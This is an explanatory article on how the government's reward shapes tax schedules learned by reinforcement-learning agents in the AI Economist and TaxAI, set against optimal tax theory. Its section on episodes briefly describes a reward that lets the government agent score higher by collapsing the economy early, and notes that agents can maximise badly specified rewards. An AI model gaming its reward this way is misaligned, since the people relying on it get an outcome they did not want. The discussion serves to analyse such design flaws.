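# How the government's objective shapes the tax policies that reinforcement-learning agents learn in simulated economies

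## Simulated economies in which the government learns

A simulated economy is a computer program that records what each household in an invented population owns, how productive it is and how much it works. The program applies fixed rules that turn work into income and income into tax. Older programs also had hand-written rules for behaviour, for example that every household saves a tenth of its wage. Since 2020, researchers have built versions in which programs called agents learn how to behave. A household agent learns how much to work, trade, save or consume in order to raise its utility, a number that represents how well off the household is. A government agent learns to set taxes, transfers and spending.

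Researchers first choose an objective for the government agent, such as growth, low inequality or household welfare. They then train the agent to maximize a reward, which is a number that the program computes at each step. Much of the research uses one of two simulators, the AI Economist or TaxAI. In the AI Economist, a handful of workers gather materials, trade and build houses. TaxAI adds wages, savings, a firm and a bank.

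Researchers use simulation partly because governments rarely run controlled experiments on a whole tax system, and such experiments would raise ethical questions. Past data are also a limited guide to the effects of a new tax, because people change how much they work when the tax changes, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) argues that its method escapes the critique because the simulated households adapt along with the tax. This is true within the simulation, but the households adapt according to a utility formula that researchers wrote, and the paper warns against applying its conclusions to the real world. Simulation can also represent governments, households, firms and banks as separate learning agents with different information and goals, an advantage that *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group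 Tax Game* (2026) stresses.

### One year in the economy

In the AI Economist, a tax year lasts 100 time steps. On the first step, the government agent sets tax rates that the household agents can see. The households then work and earn coins. At the end of the year, the program adds up each household's income, subtracts the tax it owes and divides the tax revenue equally among all households. Households carry what they hold into the next year, when the government agent can change the rates.

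*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models households, a government, a single firm that represents all firms, and a financial intermediary. Only the households and the government learn; the firm and the intermediary follow formulas. A household earns interest on its savings and a wage that depends on its productivity and hours. It pays tax on its income and wealth, decides what share of the remainder to save, and spends the rest, paying a consumption tax on what it buys. The intermediary turns savings into capital for the firm and loans to the government, so a tax that discourages saving this year can lower output in later years, even if nobody works less.

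### Brackets and marginal rates

The marginal tax rate is the share the government takes from the next unit of income. Many tax systems divide income into brackets and set a marginal rate for each. An invented example has a schedule with three brackets and two households, one earning 20 and the other 80.

| Part of income | Marginal rate | Tax from the household earning 20 | Tax from the household earning 80 |
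|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 | 30% | 0 | 9 |
| above 60 | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 2 | 22 |

The richer household faces a marginal rate of 50%, but its average rate is 22/80, or 27.5%. If the government raises the middle rate from 30% to 40%, this household owes 3 more, but the tax on its next coin stays at 50%, so its gain from one more hour of work doesn't change. A household earning 45 would owe more tax and also gain less from another hour of work.

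If the government shares the revenue of 24 equally, each household receives 12. The poorer one ends with 20 − 2 + 12 = 30 and the richer one with 80 − 22 + 12 = 70. In very small economies, equal sharing noticeably lowers the effective tax rate, because each household gets back part of any extra tax it pays. With two households, the 50% rate takes a net 25% of the next coin a household earns. With four households it takes 37.5%, and with a hundred it takes 49.5%.

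### Output and inequality as numbers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period. In a model economy without imports or exports, households consume part of this output, the firm invests part of it in capital, and the government spends the rest. Mi and colleagues write this as Y = C + X + G, where Y is output, C is consumption, X is investment and G is government spending. If output is 100, of which households consume 60 and the government spends 20, the firm invests the remaining 20. If output rises to 103 the next year, growth is 3%.

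Transfers do not appear in this sum. Moving 10 coins from one household to another does not change output, so the tax affects GDP only through how people respond to it. The AI Economist has no firm and measures production by adding up all incomes. Zheng and colleagues call their economy closed, meaning that no tax money leaves it, so total income is the same before and after redistribution.

For inequality the usual measure is the Gini coefficient. One way to compute it is to take every ordered pair of households, add up the gaps between their incomes, and divide by twice the number of households times total income:

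Gini = (sum of all gaps) / (2 × N × total income)

With incomes of 20 and 80, the gap of 60 counts twice, once in each direction, for a total of 120. Dividing this by 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.3. After the tax and transfer above, the incomes are 30 and 70, the gaps add up to 80, and the coefficient falls to 0.2.

If one household has everything, the gap is 100, it counts twice, and the Gini coefficient is 200/400, or 0.5. This is the maximum for two households, because the gap can't exceed total income. In general the maximum is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.75 for four households and 0.99 for a hundred, so raw Gini coefficients from a four-household world and a large population aren't directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues correct for this with an equality score that is 1 when all households have the same income and 0 when one has everything. For two households it equals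 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient, so incomes of 20 and 80 score 0.4.

It also matters whether the government's reward measures inequality in income or in wealth. Mi and colleagues give an example with two households. One owns 1,000 and earns 50 from work, and the other owns 100 and earns 100 from work. Savings return 4%, so their incomes are 90 and 104. After a 20% income tax, the Gini coefficient is 0.036 for income, which is close to perfect equality, but 0.373 for wealth. A government agent with a reward based on income alone would have almost no inequality to correct in that economy.

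### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program through the consequences of its own actions. In the standard account (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward and a new observation. The rule that turns the agent's observations into actions is called its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that economists use "policy" differently, to mean a rule that a government sets, such as a tax schedule. The government agent's policy, in the reinforcement-learning sense, is a neural network, and the tax schedule is its output.

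A government agent acts by setting tax rates and sometimes a level of spending. It always observes only part of the economy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that in TaxAI, households see their own savings and productivity as well as group averages, while the government sees only economy-wide figures. In the AI Economist, the government agent can see what each worker owns but not how skilled the worker is.

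Training starts from a network with random settings, so the first tax schedules are arbitrary. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which led to better results than expected become more likely. "Better" refers to the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the present reward, r₁ the next, and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

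where γ, the discount factor, usually lies a little below 1. TaxAI uses 0.975. A given amount of growth ten years ahead then counts for about 78% of the same growth today, and a hundred years ahead for about 8%. After training, researchers usually freeze the network and run the economy again to record the taxes, output and inequality that it produces.

An episode is one complete run of the simulated economy. In the AI Economist, an episode lasts ten tax years. In TaxAI, it lasts up to 300 one-year steps, but it stops early if a Gini coefficient passes a set limit, if consumption and government spending together exceed output, if a household goes bankrupt or if the reward calculation breaks down. Early termination can change what a reward encourages. Suppose the reward is minus 0.25 in every year. With TaxAI's discount factor, a full episode has a return of about −10, while an episode that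 collapses after 20 years has a return of about −4. The government therefore scores higher when the economy collapses early, unless the designers add a penalty for collapse. A reward that is positive in most years instead encourages the government to keep the episode going.

The network's initial settings, the actions the agent tries and the luck of each household all depend on chance. A seed is a number that fixes these random draws, so a researcher can repeat a run exactly. Murphy warns that reinforcement-learning results vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw valid conclusions, so careful studies train the same system under several seeds and report the spread. They can also use the same seed for two economies that differ in only one rule, so that both get the same random draws.

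### Why two learners are harder than one

When a household agent learns under a flat 30% tax that never changes, the same action in the same situation brings the same result on average, so the agent's estimates improve with experience. If a government agent is learning too, it may try a 60% tax and then a 10% tax, and what the household agent learned at 30% misleads it at both rates. The government agent has a similar problem, because a rate that raised little revenue earlier may raise much more once households have learned to earn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines this moving target problem by the fact that one action in one observed state can bring different rewards as other agents learn. An agent's expected return can change even while its own policy and the rules of the world stay fixed. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*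 (2025), this removes the guarantees that standard single-agent algorithms will converge.

The government moves first and the households respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. In the textbook solution, as Murphy describes it, the leader works out the follower's best response to every possible move, then picks the move that leads to the best outcome for the leader. This works for small games but is impractical in the AI Economist, where the government agent chooses among 21 rates for each of seven brackets. That makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules, and finding the households' best response to even one of them takes a separate training run.

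Researchers use two-level learning, in which households adapt to the government's policy while the government adapts to the households. In the version Rawat describes, the government agent sets tax rates at the start of each tax period, the household agents act at every step, and the program stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards. At the end of the episode, the algorithm updates both the government and household agents before the next episode begins.

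Learning can go wrong early in training. A household agent that has not yet learned to earn gets little from working, and if effort carries a large penalty and taxes are high, it may learn to do nothing. The government agent then learns from an idle population, and its reward reflects the households' incompetence more than the merits of the tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the households under random tax schedules before the government agent starts to learn. Such measures make training more stable but do not guarantee that it finds the best possible tax. Murphy notes that agents that update in parallel may never converge.

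### One method, different rewards

Murphy stresses that the user defines the reward, and that an agent can maximise a badly specified reward and still produce an outcome the user did not want. Three invented outcomes for a two-household economy show how much the reward formula matters.

| Tax | Incomes after tax and transfer | Total income | Gini coefficient | Equality score × total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
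| None | 20 and 80 | 100 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Moderate | 36 and 54 | 90 | 0.1 | 72 |
| Very heavy | 20 and 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A reward equal to total income is highest with no tax. A reward equal to minus the Gini coefficient is highest under the very heavy tax, even though that tax leaves the poorer household no better off than with no tax and cuts the richer household's income by three quarters. The product of equality and total income is highest under the moderate tax. It is the same with no tax as under the very heavy tax, though few people would rate those two outcomes equally.

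Real simulations have many more households and no table of outcomes, so the government agent has to learn what each tax leads to. The central question is how changing the reward, while keeping the learning method the same, affects the taxes the government chooses, how much the economy produces, and who gets what. Two trained governments may still differ for other reasons, since the algorithm, the random seed and the rules of the simulation can also affect the results.

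## What tax theory already said about the choice of objective

Economists compared government objectives long before anyone trained agents to set taxes. In most of their models, each household chooses only how much to earn, and nobody trades, saves or learns. Some of these models are simple enough to solve by hand, so a reader can see exactly how the objective changes the tax.

### The Mirrlees problem

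The economist James Mirrlees set out the modern version of the problem in 1971. Households in his model differ only in skill. A household with skill n that works l hours earns z = n × l, pays a tax T(z) and consumes the rest, c = z − T(z). Its utility u rises with consumption and falls with work. The government chooses the whole tax schedule T to maximise a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's situation into one number:

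W = sum over all households of G(u)

The function G rises with utility but may rise more slowly at higher levels, in which case a gain in utility for a badly-off household adds more to W than the same gain for a comfortable one. The government faces two constraints. Households and the government together can't consume more than households earn, and each household chooses the hours of work that suit it best under the tax.

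In this framework, as *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* (2018) describes it, the government sees what people earn before tax but not why they earn it. If it could see skill, it could charge skilled people a fixed sum, which wouldn't discourage them from working more. But it can't tell a skilled person who works little from a less skilled person who works a lot, so it has to tax income, which weakens the incentive to earn more.

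Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that if incomes were fixed and an extra coin meant less to people the more they had, a government that maximised the sum of utilities would equalise incomes completely. In the standard theory, such a government stops short of full equality only because taxes affect how much people work.

Mirrlees's solution gave few general rules. Optimal marginal rates lie between 0 and 100%, and later work showed that the rate on the very highest income should be zero. Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, considers the zero top rate useless in practice because it applies only at incomes that almost nobody exceeds. In US tax returns from 1992 and 1993, people with wages above any high threshold earned about twice that threshold on average, even when the threshold was $30 million.

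### What a higher rate gains and loses

Saez derives the optimal rate by considering the effect of raising it slightly. Suppose the top bracket starts at $150,000, the people in it earn $300,000 on average, and the government raises the top rate from 50% to 51%. If nobody reacts, they pay on average an extra 1% of the $150,000 they earn above the threshold, or $1,500 each, which is called the mechanical gain.

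People do react, because they now keep 49 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, a cut of 2%. The elasticity of income is the percentage by which income changes when the share people keep changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, income falls by 0.5%, or $1,500, and the government loses $750 in tax on that income, which is called the behavioural loss.

Whether the government should raise the rate further depends on how much it values money left with these people. The welfare weight g is the value, in dollars of public funds, that it places on an extra dollar in a household's hands. If g is 0 for top earners, the government counts only the $1,500 gain and the $750 loss, so it should raise the rate. If g is 0.5, it also counts half of the $1,500 as a cost to the people who pay it. Gains and losses then cancel, and 50% is the optimal rate.

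When people work less, the calculation includes only the lost tax revenue, not any direct effect of the changed hours on their well-being. Each person was already working the hours that suited them best, so a slightly shorter day makes almost no difference to them.

If people don't change their work merely because they become richer or poorer, Saez's formula for the top rate is

top rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

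where e is the elasticity and a describes how quickly the number of people thins out at high incomes. The US data give an a of about 2. With an elasticity of 0.25, a government that places no value on extra income for the rich sets a top rate of 67%. It sets 50% if g is 0.5, and no tax if g is 1. Doubling the elasticity to 0.5 with g at 0 also gives 50%, so in this range a change in values can move the tax as much as a large change in behaviour.

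A similar argument gives the marginal rate T′ at any income z:

T′ / (1 − T′) = (1/e) × (1 − H) / (z × h) × (1 − average g above z)

Here H is the share of people who earn less than z, and h is the density of people at z. A higher marginal rate at z discourages people who earn about z, but it collects money from everyone who earns more. It therefore does least harm where few people earn about z and many earn more. In the US data the middle term is high at low incomes, falls until about $80,000, rises until about $200,000 and then stays near 0.5. So a government can have good reason to set uneven marginal rates even if its weights fall smoothly with income. Zheng and colleagues later used Saez's approach as a baseline for the AI Economist.

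The objective enters these formulas only through the weights. A utilitarian government, which maximises the sum of utilities, weights each household by how much an extra coin raises its utility. A Rawlsian government gives all the weight to the worst-off household. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, suggest evaluating tax reforms with weights that society chooses directly rather than derives from a welfare function.

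Saez also points out that economists can use the formula in reverse, starting with an existing tax schedule and working out the weights that would justify it. If some of those weights are negative, the schedule is inefficient, meaning that another feasible schedule would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

### Two households under a flat tax

We can compare the objectives in a small invented economy with two households, which earn 20 and 80 without tax. The government taxes all income at a flat rate t and pays the revenue back in equal shares. Before this payment, each household keeps a share x = 1 − t of its earnings. Earnings are proportional to x, so the households earn 20x and 80x, and the elasticity of earnings with respect to x is 1. Each household ignores the effect of its own tax on the payment it receives.

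Total income is 100x. The government collects 100x(1 − x) and gives each household half, which leaves them with

poorer household: 20x² + 50x(1 − x) = 50x − 30x²

richer household: 80x² + 50x(1 − x) = 50x + 30x²

The gap between them is 60x², and the Gini coefficient is 0.3x. A higher tax lowers output and inequality at the same rate.

A government that values only output maximises 100x and sets no tax. If it could, it would subsidise work and fund the subsidy by charging both households a fixed sum, because it counts what people produce and ignores the effort.

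For two households, the equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient. A government that maximises equality times productivity maximises 100x(1 − 0.6x) = 100x − 60x². This is highest at x = 100/120, a tax of about 17%.

The Rawlsian government needs a measure of well-being that includes the effort of working. If the cost of effort rises with the square of earnings, earnings are proportional to x, the untaxed share. The cost in coins is then 10x² for the poorer household and 40x² for the richer one. Subtracting it from after-tax income gives utilities of 50x − 40x² and 50x − 10x². The Rawlsian government maximizes the poorer household's utility, which is highest at x = 50/80, a tax of 37.5%.

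The best tax for a utilitarian depends on how utility is measured. The sum of these two utilities is 100x − 50x², which is highest with no tax because a coin counts the same in either household. If the government adds the logarithms of the utilities instead, an extra coin counts for more in the poorer household, and the best tax is 19.5%.

An inequality-only government minimises 0.3x. It pushes the tax towards 100%, and output goes to zero.

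| Objective | Tax | Total income | Gini | Poorer household's income | Poorer household's utility | Richer household's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0% | 100 | 0.30 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Equality times productivity | 16.7% | 83.3 | 0.25 | 20.8 | 13.9 | 34.7 |
| Sum of log utilities | 19.5% | 80.5 | 0.24 | 20.8 | 14.3 | 33.8 |
| Worst-off household first | 37.5% | 62.5 | 0.19 | 19.5 | 15.6 | 27.3 |
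| Inequality only | towards 100% | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0 |

Under the Rawlsian tax, the poorer household has slightly less income than with no tax, 19.5 against 20. It is still better off because it works less, earning only 12.5 itself and receiving the rest from the government. A researcher who compared only incomes would wrongly conclude that the tax harms the household it is meant to help.

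For any flat tax that the government pays back equally, the reasoning about gains and losses leads to a short formula:

t = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)

The weights here average 1 across households, and ḡ is their average weighted by income. The Rawlsian weights are 2 for the poorer household and 0 for the richer one, so ḡ = (2 × 20 + 0 × 80)/100 = 0.4. With an elasticity of 1, the formula gives 0.6/1.6, or 37.5% again.

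### Adding two goals or multiplying them

A designer who cares about both output and equality might simply add them up with a weight. Take output as a share of its untaxed level, which is x, and subtract w times the Gini coefficient:

x − w(0.3x) = (1 − 0.3w)x

The bracket does not depend on the tax. If it is positive, the government wants x as large as possible and sets no tax. If it is negative, the government wants x as small as possible and taxes everything, which shuts the economy down. The bracket turns negative when w exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. No weight makes a moderate tax the single best choice.

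Close to the switch, every tax rate gets almost the same score. A learning algorithm would get very little signal there about which rate is better, so chance could decide which extreme it reaches. Two training runs with the same reward might then look as if they had different objectives.

The jump comes from assumptions that make both output and the Gini coefficient fall in a straight line as households keep a smaller share of their income. Output does so because the elasticity is 1. The Gini coefficient does so because the tax is flat, both households respond to it equally strongly, and the government pays the revenue back in equal shares. The difference between the two is therefore also a straight line, so its highest point is always at one end.

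If the elasticity e is below 1, output is 100 times x to the power e, which falls slowly at first as the tax rises and then faster. The weighted sum can then peak at a tax between zero and 100%. At an elasticity of 0.25, the best tax is zero up to a weight of about 0.8, 22% at a weight of 1 and 69% at a weight of 2. The jump remains if the elasticity is above 1, but the evidence favours a lower value. From past US tax changes, Gruber and Saez estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 and less than a third of that for everyone else. Even at 0.25, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 more than triples the tax, so a designer who picks round numbers could easily get a government very different from the one intended.

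The product behaves differently even with an elasticity of 1, because x(1 − 0.6x) is a curve. The value of a gain in equality or output now depends on the level of the other. If a designer gives equality more weight by raising its score to a power, the best tax rises from 17% with a power of 1 to 44% with a power of 2 and 58% with a power of 3, without jumping to either extreme.

A government that adds the logarithm of output to the logarithm of the equality score chooses the same tax as one that multiplies the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding the goals is therefore not wrong in itself, and the important choice is the scale on which each goal enters the sum. On a logarithmic scale, halving output lowers the total by the same amount whether the economy is rich or nearly ruined, and losing all output lowers it by an infinite amount. On a linear scale,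 losing all output lowers the total by a finite amount, which enough equality can offset. Any reward that combines growth with equality, including TaxAI's mixed reward, involves this choice of scale.

### Sen's index

Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, combined the two goals in a single index, mean income times (1 − Gini). Without tax, the two households have a mean income of 50 and a Gini coefficient of 0.3, so the index is 35, the same as in a society where everyone earns 35.

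The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* interprets Sen's index as the average value of the lower income when two households are drawn at random with replacement. In the example, the lower income is 80 only if both draws pick the richer household, which happens a quarter of the time, so the index is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35.

Equality times productivity, divided by the number of households, is almost the same measure, except that the second draw must pick a different household. With only two households, the lower income is therefore always the poorer household's, which is 20. In a large population, drawing the same household twice is very unlikely, so the two measures are practically equal.

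In small populations, the difference can change the best tax a great deal. Suppose half of the households earn 20 and half earn 80 without tax, and the elasticity is 0.25. The best tax under equality-times-productivity is then 67% with two households, 50% with four and 34% with a hundred. Under Sen's index it is 33% for any number of households. At the original elasticity of 1, the best tax under equality-times-productivity is 17% with two households and zero with four or more. The tax varies with the number of households only because the equality score corrects the Gini coefficient for population size, which gives inequality more weight in very small populations.

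Suppose N households are ranked from the poorest, k = 1, to the richest, k = N. As long as the ranking stays the same, one more coin for household k raises equality-times-productivity by 2(N − k)/(N − 1). This amount is the household's welfare weight. With four households, the weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so an extra coin for the richest household adds nothing. Under Sen's index, multiplied by the number of households, the weights are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, so even the richest household's income counts a little.

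### Optimal taxes with Gini-based weights

*Gini and Optimal Income Taxation by Rank* (Simula and Trannoy, 2022) puts weights of this kind into the Mirrlees problem. Its companion paper, *Bunching and Rank-Dependent Optimal Income Taxation* (Simula and Trannoy, 2020), expresses welfare as the mean times (1 − an inequality index). With the Gini coefficient as the index, a household at rank p, from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest), has a weight of 2(1 − p).

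With these weights, the last term in Saez's general formula equals p, because the average weight of the households above rank p is 1 − p. The term is 0.5 at the median and 0.99 at the point where only 1% of households are richer. Near the top, a government that maximises Gini-based welfare therefore sets almost the same rate as one that only maximises revenue from the rich. With a = 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, that rate is about 67%. In some of Simula and Trannoy's simulations, actual US taxes come close to the optimum except at the top, where the optimal rates are much higher.

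Their weights apply to utility, while Sen's index and equality-times-productivity apply to income, and this difference can change which tax is best. In the two-household example with an elasticity of 1, Sen's index is highest with no tax when calculated from incomes, but with a tax of 23% when calculated from utilities, because utility also includes the effort that households save by working less. *Optimal Non-Welfarist Income Taxation for Inequality and Polarization Reduction* studies governments that judge incomes instead of utilities. It finds that a government concerned with inequality sets marginal rates that mostly rise with income, while one concerned with polarisation, the splitting of a population into separate income groups, lowers the rate in the top bracket.

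Simula and Trannoy also describe a family of inequality indices with a parameter δ that shifts weight towards the poorest. The index is the ordinary Gini coefficient at δ = 2, and as δ grows the government's objective approaches the Rawlsian one. In the two-household example, the tax rises from 23% at δ = 2 to 31% at δ = 3 and approaches 37.5%. A designer could use δ to put more weight on the poor without the jump that a weighted sum can produce.

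### Growth and luck

In all these examples, households are unequal because they differ in skill, and the economy does not grow. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which households are identical except in their luck. Each period, chance multiplies each household's wealth by a factor that averages 1.05 without tax. The government then takes a fraction A of everyone's wealth and shares it equally. No household learns or decides anything. Without redistribution, luck compounds until one household owns nearly everything.

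In an earlier version of the model, taxes did not affect growth, so a government that cared about output and equality had no reason to stop raising them. dos Santos makes taxes reduce growth by letting the average growth factor fall to 1.05 − γA, where γ measures how strongly taxes discourage production. The paper ranks outcomes with the Atkinson index, which, like Sen's, discounts mean wealth for inequality but lets the degree of inequality aversion vary. The best tax is zero if there is no aversion, but any positive aversion puts it between zero and the maximum, at a level that rises with the aversion and falls with γ. The best tax is also between these extremes in a second version, where administration wastes part of the revenue.

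Sen's index favoured no tax in the two-household example with an elasticity of 1, but in dos Santos's model even slight aversion to inequality justifies some tax. The results differ because, without a tax, the poorer household in the example still earns 20, while almost everyone in dos Santos's model ends up with a negligible share of the wealth.

The paper's most surprising result is that a higher tax can increase inequality. With γ = 1.2, the Gini coefficient falls to about 0.20 at a tax of 56% and then rises again, because returns become so low that luck matters more in comparison. This reversal requires an extreme economy, in which the average growth factor at the turning point is about 0.38 and the population loses more than 60% of its wealth every period. dos Santos states that the reversal begins once γ exceeds about 0.37, but under the paper's own formula, the Gini coefficient falls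 steadily up to a 100% tax unless γ exceeds 1.05. The trade-off between growth and equality therefore holds much more generally than the reversal.

### Levelling down

The Gini coefficient can fall because the rich lose, even if nobody gains. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the main objection to using inequality alone as an objective. In the two-household example, every tax increase beyond 37.5% makes both households worse off while the Gini coefficient keeps falling. At a tax of 80%, the coefficient is only 0.06, but the poorer household's utility is 8.4, down from 10 with no tax. dos Santos raises a similar concern about research on wealth models, where researchers mostly judge policies by the Gini coefficient. A society with high inequality and fast-rising wealth for everyone, including the poorest, may be preferable to an equal one in decline.

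A government that only minimises the Gini coefficient gives rich households a negative welfare weight, which means it counts making them poorer as a gain even if nobody else benefits. By Saez's test, such a government can choose a tax that leaves everybody worse off than another tax would. For example, both households are better off with a 37.5% tax than with an 80% tax.

One reply is that equality should be one goal among several. Philosophers who value equality for its own sake can say that levelling down improves a society in one respect but still makes it worse overall. Sen's index fits this view because every household has a positive weight, so a loss that benefits no one always lowers the score. Equality-times-productivity fits it less well because the richest household has a weight of zero, which is why incomes of 20 and 80 got the same score as incomes of 20 and 20 in the earlier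 table of three taxes. A designer who wants such losses always to lower the score needs Sen's index or another formula that gives every household a positive weight.

Another reply is that a poorer household may gain when a richer one loses, even if its own income stays the same, because inequality itself may harm it. Zheng and colleagues cite research linking large income gaps to lost economic opportunity and worse health, and Sen described the Gini coefficient as a sum of the distress people feel when others have more than they do. The utility formulas in the examples leave these harms out. That is a reason to add them to household utility, where researchers can state how large they are, but it does not justify a tax that destroys the whole economy.

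The Rawlsian objective avoids the problem in a different way. It gives no weight to the rich household's losses, but it imposes them only when the poorest household gains, so in the example it stops at 37.5%. dos Santos suggests instead judging policies by how many people they lift above a poverty line, and expects this could favour a lower tax than minimising the Gini coefficient would.

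## The AI Economist and its two objectives, 2020 to 2022

The earlier examples of optimal taxes all come from economies simple enough to solve by hand. Zheng and colleagues built an economy too complex for that, because its households trade with each other and plan over ten tax years. They trained government agents in it under two objectives. One is equality-times-productivity, a close relative of Sen's index. The other is inverse-income-weighted welfare, or weighted welfare for short, a sum of household utilities that gives poorer households more weight. The first version of the work, from 2020, used only equality-times-productivity. The 2022 study compares both.

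### The Gather-Trade-Build world

Gather-Trade-Build is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four household agents, or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and agents collect them by moving onto those cells. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. In the 2020 version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The coins come from outside the simulation, as if a wider economy were buying the houses.

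Agents can also sell wood and stone to each other for up to 10 coins a unit. A trade goes through when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. Agents with little building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build, although the program doesn't assign these roles.

Zheng and colleagues used six maps in 2022. In the Open-Quadrant layout, which has a four-agent and a ten-agent version, agents can walk between four areas with different materials. In the Split-World layout, water separates a half with wood and stone from a half with stone only. Its four versions all have ten agents and differ in which agents start in the half with both materials.

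An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. The seven income brackets copy the US federal income tax of 2018, with one coin for every $1,000, so they begin at 0, 9.7, 39.5, 84.2, 160.7, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. The government agent sets a rate for each bracket in steps of five percentage points, but it can't move the brackets or set different rates for individual households. A household's income is the change in its coins over the year, so a builder who buys wood lowers their own taxable income and raises the seller's.

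### Household utility

A household agent's utility at any step is

u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the number of coins it owns and L is all the labour it has done so far. Each move or gathered unit adds 0.21 to L, a trade adds 0.05 and a house adds 2.1. The exponent makes each further coin worth less than the one before. An agent with 100 coins gains 0.35 from one more, and an agent with 1,000 coins gains 0.20.

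Suppose an agent with 100 coins can earn 11.3 more by building a house. Those coins add about 3.9 to its utility, and building the house subtracts 2.1. The remaining 1.8 is enough to offset the labour of about eight moves to fetch wood and stone. At a marginal tax rate of 50%, with four agents sharing the revenue, the agent keeps 7.1 coins, which add 2.4. That leaves 0.3 after building, enough for a single move, so the house is rarely worth building.

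How income responds to tax thus follows from the simulation's rules, not from an assumed elasticity. But Zheng and colleagues chose those rules, and they adjusted the labour costs, skills and exponent until incomes under the US tax schedule roughly matched the 2018 US income distribution.

### The two government objectives

For N agents who own C₁ to C_N coins, the first objective is

equality × productivity = (1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini) × (C₁ + … + C_N)

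and the second is

weighted welfare = ω₁u₁ + … + ω_N u_N

where each weight ω is proportional to 1/C and the weights add up to 1. An agent with a quarter of another's coins has four times its weight.

Only weighted welfare includes labour, so under equality-times-productivity a government agent gains nothing when households earn the same coins with less effort. The 2022 paper calls weighted welfare "utilitarian", although a strict utilitarian gives every household the same weight, and the 2020 version lists utilitarian and weighted welfare as separate options. The 2022 paper's main text bases the weights on income before tax, but its formula uses the coins that agents own, which include transfers.

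At each step, the government agent's reward is the change in the chosen measure:

r_t = swf_t − swf_(t−1)

where swf is the value of the social welfare function. These changes add up to the final value. If welfare starts at 0 and then moves to 40, 70 and 60, the rewards are 40, 30 and −10, and their sum is 60. Without discounting, the government would therefore care only about welfare at the end of the episode, and great inequality in the first year would cost it nothing if later taxes removed it.

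The discount factor is 0.998 per step, so a gain at the last of the 1,000 steps counts for 13.5% as much as a gain at the start. Rearranging the discounted sum shows that the government agent in effect maximises a weighted average of welfare over the whole episode. Earlier steps count for more than later ones, and the final state has an extra weight.

### Training in stages

Zheng and colleagues first train the households without taxes. They start with a small penalty for labour and raise it gradually, so that households don't learn to do nothing early in training. This phase lasts 50 million steps according to the text of the 2021 preprint, but 25 million according to its table of settings.

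A second phase, with taxes, lasts a billion steps. The cap on marginal tax rates starts at 10% and then rises to 100% over 27 million steps.

During this time the government agent sets its rates almost at random. The researchers arrange this through entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the quantity that training maximises. The bonus is proportional to the entropy

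−E[log π]

where π is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and E is the average over actions. From this variety, households learn how to respond to many different schedules.

The researchers then shrink the bonus, and the government agent begins to favour rates that increase its reward. Welfare falls while the random taxes are being introduced, starts to rise after about 30 million steps, and fluctuates widely as it rises. When the researchers shrank the bonus too quickly, the government agent failed to improve, because households that were still making poor decisions distorted its reward.

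Households and government both learn through proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a network. All households share one network, but they behave differently because it takes each household's own skill, location and possessions as inputs.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the best tax for Gather-Trade-Build, so Zheng and colleagues first tried their method on an economy where Saez's formula gives the best tax. A hundred agents with hourly wages between 1.24 and 159.1 each choose once how many hours to work. Utility is after-tax income minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5, which implies an elasticity of income of 0.4 for every agent. An extra coin adds the same utility for rich and poor agents, so the government has a reason to redistribute only because its objective gives poorer agents more weight.

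The government agent learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant over five seeds. Welfare was much lower with no tax or with the US schedule. This is good evidence that the method can find an optimal tax, but only when the objective is weighted welfare and the simulation has no trade or sequence of years. The paper has no equivalent test for the equality-times-productivity objective.

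### Results against other taxes

In Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax, Saez's formula and the US schedule, whose marginal rates rise from 10% to 37%. Households relearned their behaviour under each policy. The table gives the government agent's gains over Saez's formula on the Open-Quadrant maps.

| Objective | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted welfare | more than 8% | more than 2% |
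| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

The government agent scored highest on all six maps under both objectives. Its advantages were all statistically significant except the one over the US schedule on a Split-World map under equality-times-productivity.

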